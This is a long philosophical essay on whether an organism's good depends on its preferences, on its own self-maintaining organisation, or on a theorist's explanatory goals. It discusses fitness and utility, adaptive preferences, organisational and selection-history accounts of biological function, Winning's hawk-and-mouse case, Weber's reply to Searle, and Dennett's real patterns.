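Economists can put two sets of preferences on one scale with the 0-to-1 rule, which gives the least preferred option a utility of 0 and the most preferred a utility of 1. The car owner's best option then scores 1 both before and after she changes her preferences, so she gains nothing by changing them. But if she can't afford any other car, keeping the old one scores 0 on her old preferences and 1 on her new ones, so by this rule she should change them. So should anyone who could learn to want most what they already have, however little that is. Schulz worries that the rule assumes people value their top option equally under both sets of preferences, which may be false.

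Comparing different people raises a similar problem. Some philosophers argue that since all humans belong to one species, our wants should have roughly the same scale, much as our livers work in roughly the same way. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, replies that culture may shape how intensely people want things, and that even ordinary biological variation can be large. Most leaves on a sugar maple are between three and six inches across, so one may be twice the size of another. He thinks culture could also supply a common scale. If a myth teaches both a successful farming method and a stoic attitude to loss, the attitude can spread along with the method. He offers this mechanism as plausible, not established, and it would help most in comparing people who grew up on the same myths.

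The difficulty also affects James's view that any creature's desire creates an obligation "to the extent of its amount". Preferences rank one creature's options, but without an extra assumption they don't provide amounts that can be compared with another creature's.

### When selection and preference agree

Schulz concludes that natural selection and choice by preference lead to the same outcome if and only if three conditions hold:

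- Fitness and utility rank the options in the same order.
- Either only one fitness or utility function is involved, or the utilities have enough structure for comparisons across different utility functions.
- The best option nearby is also the best overall.

The last condition is there because selection works by small improvements and can get stuck before reaching the best design, as may have happened with the kangaroo's hopping. A textbook economic agent, by contrast, directly chooses the best option available.

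Preference and fitness can favour the same choice without ranking every option identically. If an animal prefers berries to seeds and seeds to bark, but berries are best for its fitness, followed by bark and then seeds, berries still come first in both rankings. The best option differs only when there are no berries. So requiring identical rankings makes most sense if preference and fitness must favour the same choice whatever options are available.

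Even if all three conditions held, fitness would not be valuable in itself. A defender of the strict view would say that the outcome was good because the organism preferred it, and that selection happened to produce the same outcome.

### Where they part

Preferences often outlast the conditions that made them useful. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a point that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, later took up. Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection can't tailor an individual's behaviour to its particular situation. An organism carries out its inherited adaptations, whatever they now lead to. For example, cheeseburgers still taste good to people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients. If taste buds maximised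 fitness, these people would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Cheeseburgers satisfy a preference that suited an environment where sugar and fat were scarce, but they may harm the people who eat them now.

Most preferences are also more general than the behaviour they produce. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, people evolved to feel hunger, and a hungry person works out that they can open a fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. This generality lets animals cope with new surroundings, but it also gives them new ways to satisfy a drive without the benefit that once came with it, as when people use contraception to have sex without reproducing.

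These examples don't show that preferences are arbitrary. Robson and Robalino (2025) argue in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that hunting and gathering refined our attitudes to risk and delay. It is harder to defend the stronger claim that people still maximise expected fitness, using expectations that date from the Stone Age. Someone who decides never to have children would then be maximising expected fitness too, and it is hard to think of behaviour that would count against the claim. The claim also misdescribes what people want, since someone who orders a cheeseburger wants the cheeseburger rather than fitness.

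None of this counts against optimality models, which, like the honeybee one, don't depend on what the animal wants.

People can also prefer things that lie outside their niche. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger recovers, the simplest desire theory implies that Parfit's life has gone better because his desire was fulfilled, even though the recovery has no effect on how he lives. Parfit found this implausible. Heathwood mentions a version of the theory on which a fulfilled desire benefits us only if we are aware of it, but this has the awkward result that a spouse's affair doesn't harm someone who never finds out.

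Selection can favour people who come to prefer what they already have. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker claims that such adaptive preferences have survival value because they make people harder to exploit than those who always prefer what they don't have. A man of the second kind would pay to swap his goat for a sheep, then pay again to swap back. A man who grows fond of his goat keeps his money. A biologist could measure whether the contented man leaves more descendants, even if an economist can't say whether he has more utility.

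### Bad information and deprivation

The strict view seems to go wrong when a preference rests on ignorance. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would satisfy his preference and make him ill. Many philosophers respond that what is good for us is what we would want if we knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. But what we would want then may not benefit us as we are now. James Griffin gives the example of caviar, which he might want if he had a trained palate, though giving him some now would do him no favour. A further revision says that what is good for us is what our informed selves would want us to have as we actually are. Heathwood replies that an informed self might despise our ignorance and wish us ill, and that stipulating that it wants what is good for us makes the theory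 circular.

He prefers to keep the original theory. He says that getting the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because being ill frustrates his other desires, such as his desire to go on a hike. This handles the pie case well, and it is also easier to apply to animals, because a dog has desires that an illness can frustrate, but it is unclear what a fully informed dog would want.

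Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with because they may leave no frustrated desire. Suppose a woman who was denied an education has truly stopped wanting one. She fits her niche and prefers it, so the strict view has trouble explaining what is wrong with her situation. Many people will still think that something has gone badly for her.

One response is to count only some changes of preference. The philosopher Jon Elster holds that adaptive preferences are defensible only if they result from conscious deliberation, which Schulz reads as an attempt to say when old and new preferences are comparable. This condition would distinguish someone who thinks hard and decides to live simply from someone who has been worn down. But it adds a standard for forming preferences that the person may not hold, and the strict view was supposed to do without such standards. Measuring the share of preferences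 satisfied won't separate the two cases either. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* describes a rural gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them. By that measure, the gardener's life goes very well, and so might the life of someone who has given up hope.

In Parfit's extreme version of the problem, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug and promises you an unlimited supply. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. If each satisfied desire adds to your well-being, you should accept. One could exclude desires that a person wishes she didn't have, but many people never reflect on their desires, and animals that can't do so would then get no benefit from satisfying any of theirs. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that truly appeal to us, as opposed to mere dispositions to seek something. The addict's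 craving might then not count. An organism's seeking something would also no longer show, by itself, that getting it is good for the organism.

### A tree without preferences

Plants challenge the strict view more directly, since they seem able to do badly without preferring anything. Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, points out that a plant repairs its injuries, makes toxins against grazing animals and moves nutrients to the cells that use them. We say that a failing tree benefits from more light and better soil, and Rolston can't see how something could benefit a tree without being valuable to it. He considers Peter Singer's reply that, because nothing matters to a plant, "there is nothing to be taken into account", and answers that things can matter *for* a plant without mattering *to* it.

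The appeal to the word "benefit" is weak, because we also say that an engine benefits from clean oil. Rolston's better argument is that a tree, unlike an engine, repairs itself and keeps itself going. He calls even a plant a valuer, in the sense that it defends its own life. Benzoni (2009), in *The Moral Worth of Creatures*, nevertheless reads him as holding that valuing requires consciousness, so that the intrinsic value he finds in nature can't depend on a subject. J. Baird Callicott, another environmental philosopher, concludes that such value must come from subjects, and in the end from human ones. On Callicott's view, a tree could have value because people value it, as in the example of the gardener and the cactus, but that doesn't tell us whether drought is bad for the tree.

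Rolston also mentions that we need vitamin B1 whether or not we have heard of it. A preference theorist can explain why a shortage is bad for someone who has no opinion about vitamins, because it makes her ill and so frustrates her other desires, just as the cherry pie did. A tree short of nitrogen has no desires to frustrate. The theorist must either deny that the shortage is bad for the tree, and treat "doing badly" as a low score on a scale only botanists care about, or accept that an organism can have its own standards without having preferences.

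## Can an organism without preferences have standards of its own?

People say that something is wrong with a blunt knife or a tree short of nitrogen. The knife's purpose, and so its standard, comes from whoever makes or uses it, while an organism seems to work toward its own growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this contrast to Aristotle and Kant. If organisms do work toward their own ends, an organism could set and enforce its own standard through the way it works, without preferring anything.

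### Selection history and the heart

The best-known account of such norms, developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, bases them on selection history. A trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier copies of it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. A heart that stops pumping malfunctions because it no longer does what selection favoured hearts for. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, note that most philosophers who explain meaning by biological norms still base those norms on selection.

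Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that a selection history leaves out what a part is doing now, so a part that has become useless would keep its function and one that has just become vital would not yet have one. They look for the norm in the body's present organisation. The heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, takes away waste and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. This keeps the body alive, and the body feeds and repairs the heart, so if the heart stops, the processes that maintain it stop too.

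On this organisational account, a part has a function if and only if three conditions hold:

- The part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
- That organisation produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces several different structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

Oxygen keeps us alive, but our bodies don't make it, so it is useful to us without having a function. A failing heart meets the last two conditions but not the first, which is to help keep the body alive, so Mossio and colleagues call it dysfunctional. Taken strictly, though, the definition implies that a failing heart has no function, and so can't be dysfunctional. They avoid this by defining functions for types of part, so that a failing heart is judged by what hearts do in bodies organised like that one.

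Not every function is vital. Blind people survive by finding other ways to get around, which Mossio and colleagues describe as a shift to a different "regime of self-maintenance". The account also defines functions broadly. Holding up glasses can be a function of the nose, because it helps the nose's owner to live in a way that keeps the nose alive too. It is only a secondary function, because a more basic way of living already depends on the nose to warm and moisten air.

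Mossio and colleagues derive a norm from this loop: the system must behave in certain ways, because otherwise it would cease to exist. But this "must" is conditional, just as an engine must have clean oil to keep running. They would answer, much as Rolston does for trees, that an organism exists only because of its own activity, so no observer has to choose survival as the condition. This explains why survival is a less arbitrary standard for judging a heart than weight or colour, but not why survival is good. Someone could accept everything they say about the loop and still agree with William James that no purely physical state is better than another.

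### Something at stake

Enactive philosophers, who explain mind through the way organisms maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings, think that self-maintenance gives rise to value. They build on a theory from the early 1970s, in which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as autopoietic, or self-producing, meaning that it is a network of processes that keeps making its own components inside a boundary. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that Maturana and Varela first called living systems "purposeless" and held that purposes belong to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind under the influence of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had connected purpose with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, an organism has to keep renewing itself or die. In an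 article published after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber argued that this need gives life a purpose of its own.

Self-production distinguishes existing from not existing, but not better from worse. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, adds adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the conditions it needs to stay alive. Suppose a bacterium uses 10 units of energy an hour and dies when its store reaches 0. With 80 units it has eight hours to live and with 20 it has two, but it is equally alive in both states. Now suppose it stops growing and starts searching for food whenever its store falls below 30. Its own regulation then distinguishes 20 from 80.

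A defender of the strict preference view could say that this bacterium prefers 80 to 20. But if any regulated tendency counts as a preference, a tree that grows toward light has preferences too, and the strict view no longer excludes trees. If a preference requires more than that, the bacterium can still have a standard through what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, without having a preference.

### The mouse and the silent hawk

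Selection-history and organisational accounts both have to specify what a part does, but the same activity can be described in many ways. Winning (2020) illustrates the problem in *Internal perspectivalism* with an invented population of mice. For many generations, their main predator has been a hawk with a distinctive sound, and their hearing has become tuned to the frequencies that dominate that sound, which he calls band B. Hearing anything else has brought the mice almost no benefit. Then a mutation makes some hawks almost silent in band B, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Whether its ears are malfunctioning depends on what selection favoured them for.

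| Candidate function | Is missing a silent hawk a malfunction? |
|---|---|
| Detecting predators that are noisy in band B | No |
| Detecting noisy hawks | No |
| Detecting hawks | Yes |
| Detecting predators | Yes |
| Detecting sounds in general | No |

Suppose good hearing saved a thousand ancestral mice from hawks. Each escape can be correctly described as detecting a sound, a predator, a hawk, a noisy hawk, or a predator that makes noise in a particular frequency band. All five descriptions fit the same births and deaths, so even a complete record of those births and deaths would give us no reason to choose one description over the others.

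Philosophers call this a generality problem, after a similar one in the theory of knowledge. Some hold that a belief is justified if a reliable kind of process produced it. Suppose you look out on a foggy night and think you see a friend under a street light. The process that produced your belief is both a case of seeing someone in a well-lit place, which is fairly reliable, and a case of seeing someone in fog, which isn't.

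Neander suggests that when a trait does one thing by doing another, we should choose the description closest to the mechanism. Winning replies that the five descriptions of the mouse's hearing aren't related in that way. This is debatable, since a mouse presumably detects hawks by detecting their noise. Even if they are related in that way, we would still need a reason to think that the description closest to the mechanism sets the standard.

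The organisational account has the same difficulty, because the ears help to keep the mouse alive under all five descriptions. Winning says that Moreno and Mossio later made functions relative to a description of how the organism maintains itself. He thinks this avoids the problem but makes the idea of a function less interesting and useful. The change also makes what the ears are for depend partly on who describes the mouse.

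### Inspectors inside the cell

According to Winning, functions shouldn't depend on an observer's interests either, so he looks for something in the organism that fixes the level of detail. An enzyme does this in a small way. It acts on one kind of molecule and reacts identically to slightly different shapes of it, so it sorts molecules into two groups without a mind. Winning argues that a system sets a standard for a part when it sorts the part's performance in this way and responds to poor performance by correcting or removing the part.

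He imagines a factory in which some robots do the work while others patrol and send any worker that fails at its task to be repaired or scrapped. The patrols' interventions determine what counts as failing. He says this would be true even if the factory had come together by chance.

Cells contain something similar. Many proteins must fold into a particular shape before they can work, and sensor proteins detect those that haven't. When too many of these accumulate, the sensors can make the cell produce molecules that help proteins fold, slow its production of new proteins or stop it from dividing. If conditions are bad enough, the sensors trigger a process in which enzymes break down the whole cell.

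Winning does not think simple feedback is enough to give a system its own standard. A controller that heats a room harder the further the temperature falls below 28°C does not determine how large a shortfall counts as failure. But some simple machines can still qualify. A boiler with a cut-out that shuts it down at 95°C divides its own performance into two kinds and responds to one of them. Winning could accept that the boiler has a standard, as he does for the accidental factory, but it would be odd to conclude that staying below 95°C is good for the boiler.

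Winning also has to explain how molecules could set a standard for a whole organ. If one detector checks for a 1 and another checks for a 5 in the next position, together they check for the sequence 1, 5. He argues that the many small checks in heart cells add up to a standard for pumping in the same way, though nobody can yet trace how. But the comparison makes the problem look too easy, because the sequence is correct whenever both digits are, while a heart can be defective even when all its cells are healthy. Some babies are born with a hole between two chambers of the heart, and the muscle around it may be healthy. If no cell responds to the hole, Winning's account seems to imply that the heart is working properly.

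He says that all the monitoring in the mouse's cells must add up to some definite standard for hearing, but this standard might not match any of the five descriptions. He compares the mouse to a frog that snaps at flies. We can't settle whether the frog detects "food" or "small dark moving things", because it has one category where English has two. Its category is still definite, even if we have no exact word for it.

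This explains why the standard may be hard to put into words, but whether the ears malfunctioned is a yes-or-no question. For Winning, a malfunction is something the organism's own monitors act against. A silent hawk does nothing to the mouse's ears that would trigger those monitors. So the account seems to imply that the ears are working properly even though the hawk eats the mouse, an answer that selection history couldn't give.

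### Mistakes

Winning's account has no obvious way to count the monitors themselves as wrong. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's healthy cells. If enforcement alone sets the standard, the healthy cells are malfunctioning. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, say instead that the immune system has made a mistake. They argue that all goal-directed activities can go right or wrong. An action can come too late, be too strong or have the wrong target, and none of this requires beliefs or desires.

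Blood clotting is one of Hill and colleagues' main examples. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. They have no receptor for injury itself. Hill and colleagues call the amino acid sequence a marker, meaning a physical sign of something that may require action. A fatty deposit in an artery can present the same sequence when there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

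Comparing the chemistry of two markers won't show which one it is correct to respond to. A sequence with a very different structure might signal injuries just as well, while a slight change to the usual one might delay clotting and be fatal. The correct response can also change with the environment. If conditions made blocked arteries more likely, slower clotting could become an advantage.

In the mouse's case, this separates mistakes from malfunctions. Noise in band B was its marker for hawks, and the marker has become unreliable. The mouse made a mistake by not fleeing, even though its ears were working as they always had.

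But it was a mistake only if the goal was to escape predators, not just to flee from certain noises. The generality problem now applies to the goal of the behaviour rather than the function of the ears. Hill and colleagues start from the claim that organisms have survival goals, such as finding food and avoiding predators, and say they know of no argument against it.

Hill and colleagues rely on the same claim to explain autoimmune disease. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy objected that Ernest Nagel's earlier theory of goals would give the immune system in such a disease the goal of destroying the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, but that it can't tell the markers on the body's own cells from those on microbes. This is plausible, but the attack would look the same whichever goal we assigned.

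### Bedau's requirement

One reason to prefer the goal of destroying infections is that it is good for the body. The philosopher Mark Bedau holds that an outcome is something's purpose only if it is good for something. Mossio and colleagues report his criticism that theories defining goals by feedback can't properly separate goal-directed systems from physical ones that merely settle into a steady state. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature, and does so again if you reheat it, but nobody thinks this is its goal. Feedback theories can also count dysfunctional behaviour as functional. In people with chronic high blood pressure, for example, the reflexes that steady the pressure can reset to the higher level and maintain it.

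Bedau's requirement excludes both cases, since cooling does the coffee no good and high blood pressure harms the patient. But it also means that we can't show an outcome is good for an organism by first showing that it is the organism's purpose. A defender of the strict preference view could accept the requirement and conclude that trees have no purposes.

### Does a candle flame have standards?

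If self-maintenance creates norms, some very simple things may have them. A candle flame vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and keeps itself hot enough to go on burning. Mossio and colleagues say its parts have no functions because everything in the flame contributes to a single pattern, whereas a cell makes distinct structures with different roles. Yet they also say that the loop of self-maintenance is enough by itself for purpose and norms, and they accept that a flame has this loop. So on their view a flame has norms even though its parts have no functions. Unless going out is bad for a flame, this weakens their account as an explanation of why drought is bad for a tree.

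García-Valdecasas raises a similar problem about autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that same reaction. He argues that autocatalysis meets the definition of autopoiesis but has no purpose. This is because, he says, self-organising processes use energy and materials as fast as they can, and so destroy the conditions they depend on. He favours teleodynamics, a theory developed by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. On this theory, purpose arises when several such processes depend on and constrain one another.

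Di Paolo's adaptivity would also exclude the flame, because a flame doesn't ration its wax. The bacterium in the earlier example, by contrast, started searching for food while it still had almost three hours to live. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues point out in *Biological Mistakes* that atoms and inorganic molecules don't make mistakes. That matches how people talk, but a critic who sees a bacterium as very complicated chemistry will ask what makes its failures mistakes when a flame's are not.

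### Who benefits?

García-Valdecasas also argues that a purpose needs a beneficiary, and that organisational accounts don't identify one. A damaged cell that takes itself apart does not maintain itself, though it may protect the body. Reproduction is even harder for these accounts to explain, since a salmon that dies after spawning has not maintained itself by spawning. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual organism, and suggest that these traits help to maintain a larger system that lasts over many generations. They add that nobody has yet developed a full theory of such systems.

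A natural reply is that a function is always a function for some system, so the same process can be bad for a cell and good for a body. But if the person describing the process chooses the system, the function again depends on the theorist's interests. Winning can answer that, in his factory example, the patrols' activity determines what belongs to the system. García-Valdecasas would say that mutually dependent processes form an individual, and that this individual can benefit.

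Winning's account, however, doesn't need a beneficiary. He takes the idea of enforcement from the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that norms of this kind need not benefit either the group that enforces them or its members. Winning says more than the others about how a standard can exist without an observer, but he gives the least reason to think that meeting it benefits anything.

### Surviving and doing well

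Even if we know who the beneficiary is, keeping it alive may not be the same as making its life go well. Nathaniel Barrett finds enactive philosophy ambiguous on this point. When enactivists define an organism's norms explicitly, the norms only rule out whatever would end the organism's existence. But enactivists also expect adaptivity to give organisms richer norms than these.

Some bacteria can turn into spores that survive for years without feeding or growing. If persisting is the only standard, a dormant spore may be doing better than a growing colony that will soon run out of food. Adaptivity doesn't remove this problem if it measures only how far an organism is from death. By that measure, a store of 80 units was better than one of 20, and the spore also does very well.

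van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, proposes a standard that includes reproduction. He conjectures that every organism contains a process that roughly estimates its own fitness. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour widely, which gives it more chance of finding something better. When the estimate is high, it varies its behaviour less and so tends to keep doing what works. In his computations, populations with this mechanism outcompeted populations whose variability was fixed. But he says that no direct evidence led him to the idea, and that the process would be very hard to detect without experiments designed to find it. If it exists, it gives organisms an internal measure of better and worse, but the measure is still fitness, which can differ from what is good for an organism.

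Others appeal to more than survival and reproduction. Nahas defines agents as systems that pursue a particular way of life, and Austin, Oderberg and Hill explain mistakes partly in terms of an organism's flourishing in *On the Nature of Mistakes in Nature* (2025). Either idea could explain why a tree that survives for decades in a pot too small for it is doing badly. But defenders of either idea must say which way of life belongs to a tree without relying on a gardener's idea of a fine specimen.

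Zebra finches come closer to having an internal standard of this kind. Hill and colleagues describe how a young male learns to sing by imitating his father, practising thousands of times. Recordings show that neurons releasing dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when his song comes closer to the one he learned from his father. His brain therefore compares each attempt with an internal model, whether or not that attempt helps him survive. But the same dopamine system is involved in wanting food and other rewards, so a finch may well have preferences. Trees have no such system, and the evidence that they have standards of their own still comes mostly from what they do to stay alive and reproduce.

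## Do purposes come from the theorist's explanatory goals?

A tree's roots take up water, hold soil in place and sometimes crack pavements. A botanist who says that roots are for taking up water picks out one of these effects. If neither a preference nor the tree's own workings made that effect the purpose, perhaps the botanist did, by deciding what to explain. Philosophers who think so disagree about how much she contributes. On one view, she chooses only the objective, such as the tree's survival, used to sort the effects. On another, her interests make it true that roots have a function at all. On a third, the roots would have the function anyway, and her interests only give her a reason to mention it.

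### Kant's guide to inquiry

Kant gave purposes a role in research without claiming to find them in nature. *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* (Nahas and Sachs, 2023) recounts his view that organisms differ from machines because they organise themselves, with each part both a cause and an effect of the others. One of his examples in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) was a tree, which grows its leaves and depends on them in turn. Kant believed that people can understand an organism only by thinking of it as if it had a purpose. He treated this as a regulative principle, meaning a rule for conducting inquiry rather than knowledge about the object. An anatomist who assumes that nothing in an animal is in vain will keep studying a gland that seems to do nothing. If she finds that it makes a hormone, she has learned what the gland does, but not that anyone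 or anything intended it.

Kant thought the human mind has to think of organisms as having purposes, so this need doesn't vary with what a particular anatomist finds interesting. He also held that we can't know whether organisms literally have purposes. Nahas and Sachs point out that one can accept much of Kant's account of organisms and still believe that their purposes are real.

### The capacity to be explained

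Later philosophers tied functions to the particular question an investigator asks. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) first rejects the assumption that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. He imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so showing the time is its function, but that isn't why the stone is there. According to Cummins, a function helps explain how a larger system does something. An assembly line can make a complicated product because its workers do simpler tasks in the right order, and each worker's function is the task that figures in that explanation.

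His definition can cover any system *s* that is able to do something, ψ. Let A be an explanation of how *s* does it. Then a part *x* has the function of doing φ, relative to A, if and only if

- *x* can do φ in *s*, and
- A appropriately and adequately explains how *s* can do ψ, partly by citing *x*'s ability to do φ.

The heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. But someone could also explain the system's characteristic noise by the sounds its parts make, with the heartbeat accounting for the throbbing. To avoid concluding that the heart's function is to throb, Cummins says some explanations are more interesting than others. An explanation is more interesting the simpler the parts' abilities are compared with the ability they explain, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complicated the way they are organised.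 Explaining a noise as the sum of smaller noises does badly on all three criteria. Cummins admits that the difference is a matter of degree, which "may be philosophically disappointing".

On this account, the investigator chooses which capacity to explain, but she doesn't decide whether hearts pump or whether pumping helps explain how oxygen reaches the muscles. Because the account includes the word "appropriately", her interests may also affect which explanations count.

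Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, applies a similar account to neuroscience. Researchers call a chemical a neurotransmitter if it carries signals from one nerve cell to another. Textbooks usually list six tests for this, though some known neurotransmitters fail at least one. For example, the sending cell must make the chemical and release it when electrically active, and something must clear it from the gap between the cells. Together, the tests show how the chemical fits into the mechanism by which the cells communicate, and none of them concerns how it evolved.

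Someone also has to decide where that mechanism begins and ends. Cells are crowded, and the parts involved in signalling lie on both sides of the cell membrane. Lee and Dewhurst note that, on many standard definitions, a mechanism is always a mechanism for producing some phenomenon. Craver says that researchers draw the boundary by asking what makes a difference to the behaviour they want to explain. That behaviour may itself be part of a larger mechanism. For example, a certain receptor helps to strengthen connections between nerve cells, which may help an animal form a map of its surroundings, which helps it find its way. The series stops at whatever behaviour the observer cares about.

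Craver thinks this suits medicine, because much of physiology studies how bodies fail. Cancer researchers describe what an oncogene (a gene that can help cause cancer) does in a tumour, though the gene probably survived despite that effect. An engineer who wants a patient to move a robotic arm by thought may use brain signals that selection never favoured for any such job. Theories that tie functions to selection or survival do not easily explain either case.

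For Craver, the observer's choice of objective also settles which parts belong to the mechanism and what counts as working normally, but the causes and effects don't depend on the observer. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, doubt that he can limit the observer's role in this way. They argue that if functions depend on a perspective, so do the levels at which smaller mechanisms nest inside larger ones. Their example is ephaptic coupling, in which nerve cells influence each other through electric fields. Its mechanism cuts across the more familiar one for signalling between cells, so researchers studying one will divide up the same tissue differently from those studying the other.

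### Searle on values, and Weber's reply

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle made the bolder claim that we can discover that the heart's function is to pump blood only because we already value life and survival. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. If we valued death above all, cancer would have the function of speeding it. When we discover a function, he says, we discover no natural facts beyond the causal ones. For Searle, the truth of a claim about function depends on our values, as does our choice of what to explain.

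Weber (2017), in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, finds two theses in this argument. The first is that functions exist only because of our values. The second is that functional terms add only those values to a description of causes, so anyone who wanted only natural facts could do without the terms. Weber rejects both theses, even while granting for the sake of argument that values depend on minds.

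His reply begins with the form of a function claim, which he writes as F(X, G, S, φ). This means that part X, in system S, has the function of doing φ with respect to a goal state G. The claim is true if and only if S's having G depends on X's doing φ. A goal state can be an activity, such as the circulation of blood, or a capacity, such as the ability to survive, and nobody has to be aiming at it. The first two rows below are based on Weber's examples, and the others apply his analysis to cases from Cummins and Searle.

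| Part | Activity | System | Goal state | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Pumping | Circulatory system | Carrying oxygen and nutrients | Yes |
| Heart | Pumping | Mammal | Survival | Yes |
| Heart | Thumping | Circulatory system | Making its characteristic noise | Yes |
| Heart | Thumping | Mammal | Survival | No |
| Tumour | Spreading | Patient | Early death | Yes |

The fourth claim could become true of a patient whose doctor caught a fatal defect by listening to her heart. Weber mentions that a fuller analysis would include the environment, which he leaves out for simplicity.

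A claim that names no goal state is incomplete, and Weber says it is neither true nor false. Once someone names the goal state, the claim doesn't mention anyone's values, and its truth doesn't depend on them. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. We choose which speed to report, but our choice doesn't change either one.

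Searle's worshippers would therefore not disagree with cardiologists about any fact. The worshippers would talk about the third row of the table, which is already true, and cardiologists would talk about the first two. Values affect which truths are worth knowing. If nobody cared about survival, perhaps nobody would bother to find out what hearts contribute to it, but hearts would contribute just as much. Weber thinks Searle has confused a fact's importance to us with its existence.

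Weber cites a dispute over "junk" DNA as a sign that biologists often leave the goal state unstated. In 2012 a large research project called ENCODE assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the human genome, and critics replied that selection maintains far less of it. Two biologists can agree about what a stretch of DNA does in a cell and still disagree about whether it has a function, if one is thinking of a biochemical process and the other of fitness.

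The reply works only if the dependence is objective. Weber thinks it can take several forms. Pumping causes blood to flow, but it is more a part of the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen than a cause of it. For survival, he suggests "grounding", in which one fact holds because of another without being caused by it. For example, the sentence "Socrates is pale" is true because Socrates is pale. Philosophers can doubt that any of these relations exist outside our minds. But Searle treats causal facts as natural, so he can't easily reject functions for that reason.

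Weber answers the second thesis by comparing "function" with "cause". The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that we can usually replace "cause" with a more specific verb. If Billy shattered a window, we add nothing by saying that he caused it to shatter. "Cause" is still useful for stating generalisations, and Weber thinks "function" is useful in the same way, because it covers everything from molecules to whole organ systems. This usefulness explains why biologists might keep the word "function" without valuing life. It doesn't show that function claims describe anything beyond the various kinds of dependence, and Weber accepts that a particular claim may describe nothing more.

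Weber's definition has a gap when either of two parts can do the job alone. Cummins had pointed out that a healthy person's left kidney isn't necessary for removing waste, because the right one can do it alone, and vice versa. So if "depends" means that waste removal would fail without the part, neither kidney has the function of cleaning the blood. Weber acknowledges a similar problem with patients on dialysis but sets it aside. A natural repair is to ask what each kidney contributes rather than what would happen without it, which would leave the reply to Searle intact.

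### Why that goal state?

Since almost any capacity can serve as a goal state, Weber's analysis implies that there may be infinitely many functions. He accepts this, but adds that only a few are scientifically interesting. Which ones are interesting depends on the branch of biology and the question being asked.

That answer doesn't explain why most people would say that a heart has failed when it stops pumping, but not that a tumour has failed when it stops spreading. On Weber's analysis the two cases have the same form, since the tumour is no longer doing its job relative to early death. He says that biological functions involve no norm beyond the fact that a part might not do what it is able to do. A norm that favours the heart has to come from choosing survival over death as the goal state, and the four-place claim gives no reason for that choice.

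Searle can therefore keep part of his view. Our values may explain why we call a strong heart a good one, even if they don't make it true that the heart keeps us alive. Philosophers who base functions on self-maintenance would say instead that the organism singles out survival by the way it works. Weber expects them to reject his claim that a function must be relative to a stated goal. Craver leaves the choice to us. He says we have to justify for ourselves why we call one state healthy and another diseased, and can't appeal to evolution to do so.

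### Dennett's real patterns

Another, more practical way to choose between goals is to ask which of them helps us predict what the system will do. This is the basis of Dennett's intentional stance. We could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by calculating what every part of its circuits will do, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will find a good move.

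Dennett's paper *True Believers* (1981) argues that a goal is more than a convenience for predictors who can't handle the physics. It describes imaginary Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. When someone orders shares in a company, they foresee every finger movement. But the buyer could have placed the same order by phone, by letter or through a friend, each with completely different movements. Martians who knew only the physics of the actual case would miss what these alternatives have in common.

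*Real Patterns* (1991) makes this idea more precise. Suppose a picture consists of 1,000 dots, each black or white. Listing them one by one takes 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If the dots form regular stripes, apart from ten that are the wrong colour, we can instead state the rule for the stripes and list the exceptions. Locating one dot among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so the exceptions take about 100 bits, and the rule adds a few more. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, so the stripes are real even though the rule is wrong about ten dots. If someone had coloured each dot by tossing a coin, there would almost certainly be no description much shorter than the list.

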